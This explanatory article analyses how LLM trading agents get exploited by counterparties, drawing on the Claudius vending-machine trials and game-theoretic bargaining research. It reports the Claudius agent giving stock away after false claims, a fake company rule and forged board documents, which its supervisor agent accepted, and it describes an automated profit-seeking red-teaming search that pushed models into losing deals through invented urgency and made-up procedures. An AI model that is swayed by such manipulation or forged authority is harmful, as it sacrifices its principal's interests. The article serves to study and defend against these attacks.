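# Security of LLM Agents That Trade with Strategic Counterparties: A Game-Theoretic View

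## Agents that trade for someone else, and the games they play

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to text. An LLM agent is such a model connected to software that turns some of its output into actions, such as sending a message, changing a price or placing an order with a supplier. People and firms have begun to let these agents buy, sell and bargain for them, often against someone who would profit if the agent did its job badly. An agent is more secure the less value the other side can extract from it by any means the rules of the trade allow. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, provides most of the concepts needed to work out how much value that is.

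In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal let an agent of this kind run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had proposed the trial, and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that experiments with AI-run businesses, set up the machine. The agent, which Anthropic had nicknamed Claudius, ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Joanna Stern, who hosted the trial, writes in an article republished by To Vima that Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another told it that it was breaking a company rule, which was fake, and had to stop charging,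 so all prices went to zero. Around the same time Claudius approved the purchase of a live fish, some wine and a PlayStation 5, which staff had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes", and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the paper returned the console.

After a week, Anthropic introduced a second version with a newer model and a second agent, "Seymour Cash", which acted as chief executive and supervised Claudius. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Because the old approach no longer worked, the reporter with the Soviet story used forged documents to undermine Seymour's authority. One described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the staff. Another recorded a supposed board vote to suspend Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted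 it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

### Project Vend before and after its repairs

The newsroom trial grew out of Project Vend, a shop Anthropic had run in its San Francisco office since the spring of 2025. Anthropic reports that in the first phase, Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a fad among the staff, without looking up what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then sold at a loss. Claudius also gave discount codes to people who asked, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

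Anthropic and Andon Labs changed a lot at once for the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists newer models, a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and Seymour Cash was added. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

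It is hard to say which change improved the shop's results. Seymour, the chief executive, approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. The customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Business with people who dealt in good faith improved, but Claudius was still "a mark" for staff who set out to trick it.

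All this is evidence that such failures happen, but it is weak evidence of how often. The models are old, Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation, and its head of red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) told the Journal that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. Later models run shops much better, at least in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average final balance of about $15,500.

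Agents have done less well running real shops. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running a Stockholm café for Andon Labs, which said the model ordered too much and was "easy to fool", according to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started 15 small businesses with real money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), all 15 lost money over the 77 hours, and the model with the smallest average loss, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing.

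Profit in ordinary trading is a poor guide to security. An agent can evidently lose money without being exploited, because it finds no customers or orders too much bread. It can also run a shop at a profit every week and still give its stock away to the first person who tells it a convincing lie.

### Principals and counterparties

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. In Project Vend, the principal let the agent, Claudius, choose stock, set prices, decide when to reorder and handle all conversation with customers. The principal kept control of payments. Even in the second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so that a human would see each purchase first. A principal mostly delegates judgement. It states a goal in a few sentences, such as making a profit, and the agent has to work out what serves that goal in each conversation, without the principal present.

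The counterparty is the other side of the transaction. It may be a person or another agent, as in Project Deal, a later Anthropic marketplace where bots bargained with bots, which PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes. Developers of AI assistants usually think about users, whose requests the assistant exists to fulfil, and attackers, whose input it should reject. A counterparty is neither, because both sides gain if they make a deal, but any gain one makes on the price is the other's loss. An agent that turns customers away therefore fails, just as it does when it sells cubes below cost. One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, and so missed a gain of as much as $85.

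Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's troubles came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". On that reading, the agent treated its counterparties as users. But treating them all as attackers would not work either, because an agent needs much of what they tell it. In the second phase, an employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Claudius and Seymour were ready to go ahead until a colleague wrote that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The colleague was right, and Seymour cancelled the plan. But the journalist who cited a company rule to make Claudius stop charging was lying. Both messages came over the same chat service from people with no special authority, and both claimed that the agent had overlooked a rule, so the agent could not tell from their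 form alone which was honest.

### Two ways to test for security

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) observes that AI security research has mostly focused on single models. This research typically studies jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to drop its safety rules, and prompt injection, which is text from an outside party that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Researchers therefore usually test an agent by running a collection of previously successful attacks against it and counting how many succeed. This test takes few resources and is repeatable, it allows comparison between agents, and each failure points to something specific to repair.

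Claudius would have done fairly well on part of such a list. Anthropic credited it with resisting jailbreaks in the first phase because it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it also sold tungsten at a loss to people who asked politely.

The alternative is to ask what a self-interested party could learn to make the agent do. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) replace the list with an automated opponent that searches for whatever earns it the most. They argue that a real counterparty is adaptive, meaning that it changes its behaviour based on past outcomes to earn more, rather than committing to one trick. It may invent a deadline, open with an extreme figure so that later ones look moderate, or disclose only the facts that suit it. Much of this is ordinary haggling, which a filter for malicious text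 would have no reason to stop. Wang and colleagues therefore define an adversary by outcomes, counting any way of interacting that reliably leaves the agent worse off, whatever the messages look like.

Anthropic turned to the Journal partly because its own staff had lost interest in fooling Claudius after many months. A counterparty that earns money from each successful attack has a reason to continue after people who attack for fun get bored.

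The strategic approach requires outcomes that someone can score, and Wang and colleagues limit their claims to settings where that is possible. A leaked secret or an angry customer has no agreed value. Failing to find a way to exploit an agent also does not prove that none exists, since a better search might find one. The approach's definition of an adversary is odd too, because it includes any customer who reliably bargains well. If the shop sells a cube for a dollar above cost after a long negotiation, it is unclear whether its security has failed or it just met a good negotiator. A small worked example helps to separate the two.

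### Splitting 100

The example is the simplest of the four games that Wang and colleagues use, a form of what economists call ultimatum bargaining. A game in this sense consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. Here two players, A and B, have 100 units to divide, and a deal costs each of them 30. They alternate for at most ten turns. On a turn a player can send a message, propose a split, accept the other's proposal or walk away. If they agree that A gets *u*<sub>A</sub> and B gets *u*<sub>B</sub>, where the two shares add up to 100, the payoffs are

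*s*<sub>A</sub> = *u*<sub>A</sub> − 30 and *s*<sub>B</sub> = *u*<sub>B</sub> − 30.

These payoffs are the players' surpluses, or what each gains from the deal after subtracting its cost. The surpluses add up to 40 in any deal. If the players reach no agreement, both get zero. This payoff from walking away is the outside option. It determines each player's reservation price, the worst terms at which a deal leaves the player no worse off than no deal. In this game, the reservation price is a share of 30. Each player also has private information, because it knows its own cost but cannot see the other's. For example, A can say that its cost is 45, and B cannot check.

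Suppose B is about to accept a share of 25. Accepting would leave it with −5, while refusing would leave it with zero. Accepting is therefore a dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some other available action and is sometimes worse. Rules of behaviour can be dominated too. A rule of accepting anything from 20 upwards does worse than a rule of accepting anything from 30 upwards when the offer falls between 20 and 30, and equally well otherwise. Accepting 31 is not dominated, because although it yields a surplus of only 1, holding out might have brought more or might have ended the talks, and B cannot calculate which.

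This partly answers the question about the good negotiator. The surpluses add up to 40, so whenever A earns more than 40, B's surplus must be negative. B could have avoided that loss by refusing, so accepting was a mistake however clever A was. An auditor can establish this from the final split and the two costs, without reading the conversation.

In an even simpler version of the game, A makes one offer, B accepts or refuses it, and A has learned from earlier rounds the smallest share B will accept. A would take advantage of B by offering exactly that minimum, as long as A still gains from the deal. This is A's best response, the strategy that earns A the most against B's strategy.

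| Smallest share B accepts | Share A keeps | A's surplus | B's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 60 | −20 |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| 45 | 55 | 25 | 15 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. One example is A offering 45 while B accepts nothing below 45. A would lose the deal by offering less and give units away by offering more, and B cannot get more than 15 while the offer stays at 45. The same reasoning works for every minimum from 30 to 70, so equilibrium alone does not determine how the 40 will be divided. It does rule out the top row, where B would gain by refusing, and any other outcome that leaves a player below zero.

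Economists often narrow the prediction further. If A can make a single offer and then leave, B's insistence on 45 is not credible, because B gains 5 by accepting an offer of 35 and nothing by refusing it. The textbook result is that the player making the offer takes nearly all of the 40. That prediction is much less reliable with ten turns, counter-offers and hidden costs, where a player can get a better price if the other side believes its stated minimum.

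In the second row of the table, B never takes less than its cost, so it makes no dominated choice, but it still earns nothing once A knows its limit. This is a problem for anyone who deploys such an agent. An instruction never to accept a loss would have stopped Claudius from selling cubes below cost, but the shop still would not have made a profit from customers who had worked out the lowest price it would accept.

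### Three other games

Wang and colleagues use three more games with the same elements. In a first-price auction, two bidders each value an item at 30 and submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder gets the item and pays its bid, while the other pays nothing. In a bilateral trade, a seller whose cost is 40 and a buyer who values the good at 80 negotiate a price, and both gain at any price in between. In the jointly funded project, which economists call a provision-point game, two contributors privately pledge money towards a project that costs 100 and would be worth 70 to each of them. They get their pledges back if the total falls short.

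Plain mistakes are easy to spot in two of these games. A buyer should not pay more than 80, a seller should not take less than 40, and a contributor who pledges more than 70 has nothing to gain and may lose. The auction is harder to check. Bidding above 30 is the same kind of mistake, but a cunning rival gains nothing from it. The rival does better by talking the agent into bidding 1 and then winning the item for 2. The agent's payoff is then zero, the same as if it had lost fairly, so a check for negative payoffs alone would miss the manipulation.

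## How to measure robustness against a strategic counterparty

A measure of robustness must compare what the agent earned with what it could have earned, to distinguish a manipulated bidder from one that lost fairly. It must also cover everything the counterparty might do, including things nobody has tried yet. Game theorists have several measures that do this. They agree in zero-sum games, but trade is not zero-sum, so the choice of measure affects which agents look secure.

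### What an agent can guarantee itself

Let *x* be the strategy of the target agent, whose robustness is being measured, and let *y* be the counterparty's strategy. A strategy is a complete rule for what to say and do at every point. For an LLM agent, it consists of the model, its instructions and the software around it. In the game of splitting 100 units, B is the target agent and A is the counterparty. B's surplus depends on both strategies and varies between plays because LLM replies are partly random, so let *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *y*) be B's average surplus over many plays.

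Suppose A does whatever hurts B most. The highest payoff that B can still be sure of is its security level:

*V* = max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *y*).

B's security level in this game is zero. B can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing every offer, but it cannot guarantee more, because A can also refuse everything.

Exploitability is the distance an agent can fall below a benchmark when the other side optimises against it. For zero-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to zero, *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) gives the usual definition, with the equilibrium value of the game as the benchmark. In such games this value equals *V*, so

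*E*(*x*) = *V* − min<sub>*y*</sub> *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *y*).

Exploitability can be measured against benchmarks other than *V*, and a figure for it means little without its benchmark. For example, an agent that turns down every offer has zero exploitability against a security level of zero, even though it never trades.

Playing cautiously can lower a player's payoff even in a zero-sum game. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with probability one third cannot lose on average, but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of play with low-regret learning methods, which earn nearly as much as the best single fixed strategy would have.

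Some researchers use a different formula under the same name. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. This average is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which makes it a poor test of security in trade. If B accepts any offer of 30 or more and A offers 30, neither can gain by switching, so the average is zero even though B earns nothing.

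### Opponents who want profit and opponents who want harm

The minimum in *E*(*x*) corresponds to a counterparty who will accept any loss to hurt B, but most counterparties just want to earn money. If A seeks only profit, B earns *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) is A's best response to *x*.

In a zero-sum game, a profit-seeking A and a vindictive A behave identically, because A's payoff is the negative of B's, so maximising one minimises the other. The same is true whenever the payoffs add up to a constant. In the splitting game, they add up to 40 if there is a deal and zero if there isn't, so the two opponents can behave differently. A profit-seeking A would accept an even split, while a vindictive A could reject it, giving up its own surplus of 20 to deprive B of the same amount.

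*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) recommends a worst-case assumption when the other side's payoff is unknown: that it is the exact negative of one's own. This gives a safe bound and makes sense if a competitor might want the shop to fail. It is too pessimistic to be useful for ordinary customers, because an agent that would get 20 from any sensible buyer scores no better than one that would get nothing.

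### A deployed agent has already moved

A firm chooses an agent's model and writes its instructions, and customers then decide how to deal with it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, names two requirements: the leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before moving. A deployed agent roughly meets both, because it follows the same rule with each customer until the firm changes something, and a customer who returns often enough can work out the rule. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, describes the same order of moves, in which the attacker goes last and adapts to whatever the defender has deployed.

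The most a leader can earn this way is its Stackelberg value:

*L* = max<sub>*x*</sub> *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *r*(*x*)).

If the follower has several equally good responses, the usual convention is that it picks the one the leader prefers. Conitzer uses a small game to show the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

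| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower prefers Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better by committing to a fair coin toss between Up and Down. Left and Right are then equally good for the follower, and if it plays Right, the leader averages 2.5. Announcing Down without committing to it would not work, because the follower knows the leader would gain by switching to Up.

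The leader's security level in this game is 1, below its Stackelberg value of 2.5. In a zero-sum game the two would be equal. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) explains that an optimal leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its equilibrium strategy and the follower, who by convention breaks ties in the leader's favour, would respond at least as favourably. The program that scheduled police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport was based on this reasoning. The police committed to a random pattern that an attacker could watch for as long as he liked.

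So going first should be an advantage, but most LLM agents are committed to poorly chosen habits because nobody worked out in advance how a profit-seeking customer would respond to them.

The comparison with Stackelberg games is limited because a follower in the theory sees the leader's strategy, while a customer sees only how some deals turned out. Korzhyk and colleagues note that attackers may not bother to gather information about a defence when it is hard to get, in which case a model with simultaneous moves fits better. That model probably suits a one-time buyer of crisps, while a supplier that trades with the same agent every day is closer to a Stackelberg follower.

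### An agent with a fixed threshold

Suppose that B accepts any share of at least *t* and refuses anything less, and that A makes one offer in each round. A can find *t* by trial and error. If *t* is a whole number from 0 to 100, halving the remaining range with each offer takes at most seven rounds. From then on A offers exactly *t*, provided *t* is at most 70, and the surpluses are

*s*<sub>A</sub> = 70 − *t* and *s*<sub>B</sub> = *t* − 30.

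The table compares this profit-seeking A with two other versions of A. One wants only to hurt B. The other has committed to keeping exactly 60 and leaves if B refuses.

| *t* | A's surplus, seeking profit | B's surplus, A seeking profit | B's surplus, A seeking harm | B's surplus, A committed to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | −25 | −25 | 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
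| 70 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

At *t* = 5, the counterparty takes 95 and B loses 25. At *t* = 30, B earns nothing, as before, and at *t* = 50 both sides get 20. The *t* = 5 case is relevant in practice, since an optimised opponent averaged exactly 65 against one open model in Wang and colleagues' tests for *Profit is the Red Team*.

The harm column is the same for every threshold from 30 up. If a tester measures exploitability against the security level, these agents all score zero, even though a profit-seeking customer would leave one of them with nothing and another with the entire 40. That 40 is B's Stackelberg value. It depends on the convention about ties, because at *t* = 70 A gains nothing from the deal and could just as well leave. A demand of 69 would get B 39 regardless of the convention.

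Demanding 69 is risky for B. If A has committed to 60, only 40 is left for B. An agent with *t* = 50 refuses it and both sides get nothing, while an agent with *t* = 5 accepts and gains 10. B can also overestimate what A can afford. If a deal costs A 55, A cannot give B more than 45 without losing money, and a threshold of 50 prevents a deal worth 15 to the two of them together. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a leader has to know the follower's payoffs to compute its best commitment, while the follower only needs to see what the leader has committed to. A firm that deploys a trading agent must therefore guess its customers' costs, while the customers can watch the agent.

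### Losing deals and poor shares

The thresholds 5 and 30 stand for two different failures. A losing deal leaves the agent worse off than walking away would have, while in a deal with a poor share it at least breaks even but gets less than it might have.

A losing deal is easy to identify because it leaves an agent worse off than its outside option. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) counts such deals separately. Five models released in 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, bargained with each other over prices in 15,000 negotiations. In two thirds of these, some price would have suited both sides, and every model accepted a losing price less than 1% of the time. In the rest, no such price existed, so any deal had to be a losing one for at least one side. Buyers still accepted a losing price at most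 0.4% of the time, while the rate for sellers ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

These rates are low, but the models had instructions to check their own payoff before every decision. None of their opponents had searched for a weakness, so the rates measure the models' arithmetic in ordinary bargaining.

To assess poor shares, Bergemann and colleagues report how much of the available gain each side captured. If a buyer values a good at 80, it costs the seller 40, and they agree on a price of 50, the buyer captures 30 of the 40 available, or 75%. These shares describe the deal, but calling the seller's 25% a failure also requires a view of what the seller should have got.

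An equal split, the obvious candidate, is ambiguous when the parties' costs differ. If a deal costs A 30 and B 45, halving the 100 units gives A a surplus of 20 and B a surplus of 5. To equalise the surpluses at 12.5, B must receive 57.5 units. Neither rule accounts for alternatives elsewhere, although a party with a better alternative would normally expect better terms.

Equilibrium doesn't give a single answer either, since B's surplus can be anything from zero to 40. Economists get a single answer by adding assumptions, such as how much each side loses by waiting, but an agent's developer rarely knows how impatient its customers are.

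One could instead compare the agent's earnings with what a person would have earned in its place, but the result depends on which person is chosen. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which patient buyers got lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. An agent might beat the average eBay seller and still be easy for a professional buyer to exploit.

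The choice of benchmark can substantially change the size of a reported failure. The agent with *t* = 5, which ends up at −25, has an exploitability of 25 measured against the outside option and 45 measured against an equal split. The larger figure combines 25 from accepting a losing deal and 20 from not getting the share that the benchmark assigns to the agent. Everyone can agree on the 25, so it makes sense to report the two parts separately. Developers should also not focus only on reducing losing deals, because an agent can avoid them all by refusing to trade. For this reason, Bergemann and colleagues track the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

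### What a test can establish

All these definitions involve a maximum or minimum over every strategy the counterparty could use. A tester can only try some of them. Leaving aside sampling error, and with *b* as the benchmark,

max<sub>tested *y*</sub> (*b* − *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *y*)) ≤ max<sub>all *y*</sub> (*b* − *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *y*)),

because the worst strategy in a collection is at most as bad as the worst one overall. A finite test set therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, and a good score may just mean that the damaging strategy was not in the set. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, tests a trained buyer against sellers who beg, insult or refuse to budge. The buyer kept a positive surplus against all of them, which is encouraging, but a seller who lies about the rules of the negotiation would be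 a new experience for it.

The inequality applies to harm. When the counterparty searches for profit, a better search always finds at least as much profit, but it doesn't necessarily leave the agent worse off. A buyer that searches poorly might demand 60 from an agent with *t* = 50 and get no deal. Once it learns to offer 50, both sides gain 20. Testers should therefore report both what the counterparty earned and what the agent lost.

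A computer can find the exact best response in a small game, but in a large one the tester has to search for it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does this by fixing one player's strategy and training a second program to beat it with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In two small games where the exact answer could also be computed, the method found between 86% and 99.6% of the exploitability of a player that moved at random. In a much larger version of poker, it found only 69% of the exploitability of a player that simply called every bet, so a search can evidently miss a lot even when the weakness is obvious.

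Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability does not distinguish a strong chess player with one obscure weakness from a player who resigns every game, since the right opponent can beat both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. This seems right for trade, where a counterparty will search only as long as it expects the search to be profitable.

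### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. These programs played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query it for its response to any position. The first one won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training against the patched KataGo.

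The new search found a second adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it was so bad at Go in general that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, and apparently those games had rarely included the positions in which it was weak.

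In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to repair the flaw. First, they trained KataGo on examples of the ring attack. This cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but after some further training the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of the attack. Second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A newly trained adversary still beat the final program in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. Third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and an adversary trained against the new program won 78% of games.

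The defences did help somewhat. The adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defended program searched eight times as deeply before each move. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack. A list of known attacks is therefore a misleading test, because an agent can learn to pass it without becoming much harder for a new opponent to beat.

Later work has made the search require less computation and extended it beyond board games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an adversary to search for situations in which an agent plays badly. For LLM agents, *AutoDojo* rewrites prompt injections until they get past the current defence, and starts over if someone improves it. The defences that held up best against it restricted where the inputs to an agent's actions could come from, rather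 than trying to recognise malicious text. Wang and colleagues' *Profit is the Red Team* applied the same kind of search to bargaining, with profit rather than victory as the objective.

Robustness is in some ways easier to achieve in Go than in a market. Go allows few moves at each turn, and Tseng and colleagues argue that playing well and being hard to exploit do not conflict there. A trading agent needs to cooperate with honest customers, and *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) argues that agents trained where cooperation is rewarded may learn to cooperate in ways that others can exploit. But a trading agent can always decline a deal, whereas a Go player cannot avoid defeat by refusing to play on. The Go results are therefore a stronger warning about getting a poor share of the gains from a deal than about accepting deals at a loss, which a simple price check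 can prevent.

### Does game theory fit agents that talk?

An obvious objection to using game theory here is that its standard models assume too much, namely that players know the payoffs, choose rationally and pick from a list of possible actions. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, calls full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs "increasingly untenable" in cybersecurity, but he proposes to rebuild the theory rather than drop it.

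LLMs fall short of textbook rationality. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asked models what they expected their opponent to do and compared their answers with how they then acted. In 8.5% of trials with two available actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini would have raised its expected payoff by acting on its own stated beliefs. With modestly more actions, the figure was 28.1%.

Language makes robustness even harder to measure, because nobody can list everything a negotiator might say. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), a study of a party game built on lying and persuasion, warns that an agent could play perfectly within a limited set of statements and still lose to a statement outside that set. It can also be unclear whether a message counts as an offer, as when a seller writes "these usually go for 60". Bergemann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity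 by having their agents submit binding offers through a separate command, so the conversation can influence a deal but can't create one.

Measuring outcomes requires none of these assumptions. Exploitability is defined for any strategy, and it is meant to detect irrational ones. The counterparty does not need to know the target's payoffs, since it can keep whatever earned it more. Evaluators do not have to list the possible messages if a program can write new ones and the rules assign a numerical payoff to each outcome. Researchers who model markets have long used a similar approach, which *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) surveys. They simulate strategies against each other, build a game from the recorded payoffs, and use it to decide which strategies to add next.

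This reply is convincing as far as finding failures goes. If a search repeatedly gets an agent to accept 5 out of 100, the agent is exploitable, regardless of whether either side was rational or what words they used.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of good results, because the maximum over all *y* still includes every message anyone could write, and a search that finds nothing has covered only a tiny part of them. It also fails where an ending has no agreed value. A profit-seeking opponent represents only counterparties who want profit. A confused or spiteful customer can leave an agent with no deal where a clever one would have paid a fair price.

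The objection from language is weaker when there are few possible outcomes. If software outside the model blocks every share below 30, we know that no message can push B's surplus below zero, without having to search through the messages. A block at 50 would be just as immune to persuasion, but B would lose every deal with a counterparty who cannot give it that much.

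## How a counterparty learns to exploit a fixed agent

A counterparty can exploit a trading agent by trial and error, without understanding why the agent is weak. It can try many ways of dealing with the agent, see which earn the most, and then try variations on those. Wang and colleagues automated this process for the four games described earlier and called it profit-driven red teaming. Agents that had bargained sensibly against an ordinary opponent often lost money once the opponent had practised on them.

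### A search guided only by profit

The target agent has the same model and instructions in every episode (one complete play of a game). The counterparty is also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and only its instructions change. The initial instructions describe the game and tell the counterparty to maximise its own payoff. The search then looks for the instructions that earn the most on average against this target. In the notation above, it looks for *r*(*x*), the best response to the target's strategy *x*, among the strategies that written instructions can produce in GPT-5.2.

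The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a pool of instructions for the counterparty.
2. Write three variants of each set of instructions in the pool.
3. Let each variant play several episodes against the target, and average the counterparty's surplus.
4. Keep the four variants with the highest averages as the new pool.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 five times in all, then return the best variant in the final pool.

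This small search covers at most 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 variants, or 48 if the first pool contains a single set of instructions.

Wang and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding jailbreaks. The original method needs a second language model to judge how well each attack worked. Wang and colleagues replaced that judge with the counterparty's payoff, which the rules of the game determine. Nobody has to supply a list of attacks or label transcripts as deceptive. But a single number carries little information. It doesn't show which sentence persuaded the target, so the search can only find that out by trying more variants.

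After the search, the counterparty plays 20 new episodes against the same target with the winning instructions and 20 with the original ones. The comparison uses new episodes because the best of 60 variants probably scored highest partly by luck, so its average from the search would overstate what the counterparty can earn with it.

Every game lasts at most ten turns, and the costs and values never change:

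| Game | Parameters | Most the two sides can gain together | Target must lose if the counterparty earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting 100 | a deal costs each side 30 | 40 | more than 40 |
| Bilateral trade | buyer's value 80, seller's cost 40 | 40 | more than 40 |
| Jointly funded project | costs 100, worth 70 to each side | 40 | more than 40 |
| First-price auction | item worth 30 to each bidder | 30 | (no such level) |

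In the joint project, a counterparty that earns more than 40 has pledged less than 30, so the target must have pledged more than 70 for something worth 70 to it. In the auction, the loser pays nothing, so no level of counterparty earnings implies that the target lost money. Wang and colleagues instead treat a surplus of 25 or more as a warning sign, because a bidder can earn that much only by winning with a bid of 5 or less, which a sensible rival would have beaten.

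### What the practised counterparty earned

Wang and colleagues tested six models as targets. The table gives the counterparty's average surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Splitting 100 | Trade | Auction | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
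| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 17.25 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 9.15 → 27.6 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.75 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 7.62 → 16.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The counterparty earned more after the search in all 24 cases. Before the search, the six targets had almost the same results in the splitting game, where a surplus of about 20 corresponds to an even split, but afterwards their results differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 5 units out of 100 in all 20 episodes and lost 25 each time.

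The target was selling a day's use of an H100, a chip for running AI models, and the counterparty was the buyer, so the price is 80 minus the counterparty's surplus. GPT-OSS-120B's average selling price fell from 50.90 before the search to 19.74 after it, well below its cost of 40. After the search, Qwen3-32B sold at 31.25, MiniMax-M2.5 at 31.50, GLM-4.6 at 34.75 and Kimi-K2 at 39.50, all below cost. GPT-5.2 still made a small profit at 43.25, down from 62.15. These prices, calculated from surplus, assume that every negotiation ended in a deal. That seems safe, because a single failure among the 20 negotiations would have produced wider confidence intervals than Wang and colleagues report.

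The joint project went even worse for GPT-OSS-120B. In every episode, the counterparty's surplus was 70, which means that it pledged nothing and the project still went ahead. The target therefore pledged at least 100 for something worth 70 to it. In the auction, the counterparty averaged 29.15 out of a possible 30 against the same model, so it must have won all 20 times, paying 0.85 on average.

In the three games with 40 to share, the counterparty averaged more than 40 in 12 of 18 cases, so the target lost money on average in those cases. The counterparty relied mostly on urgency and on made-up procedures and constraints, rather than on jailbreaks.

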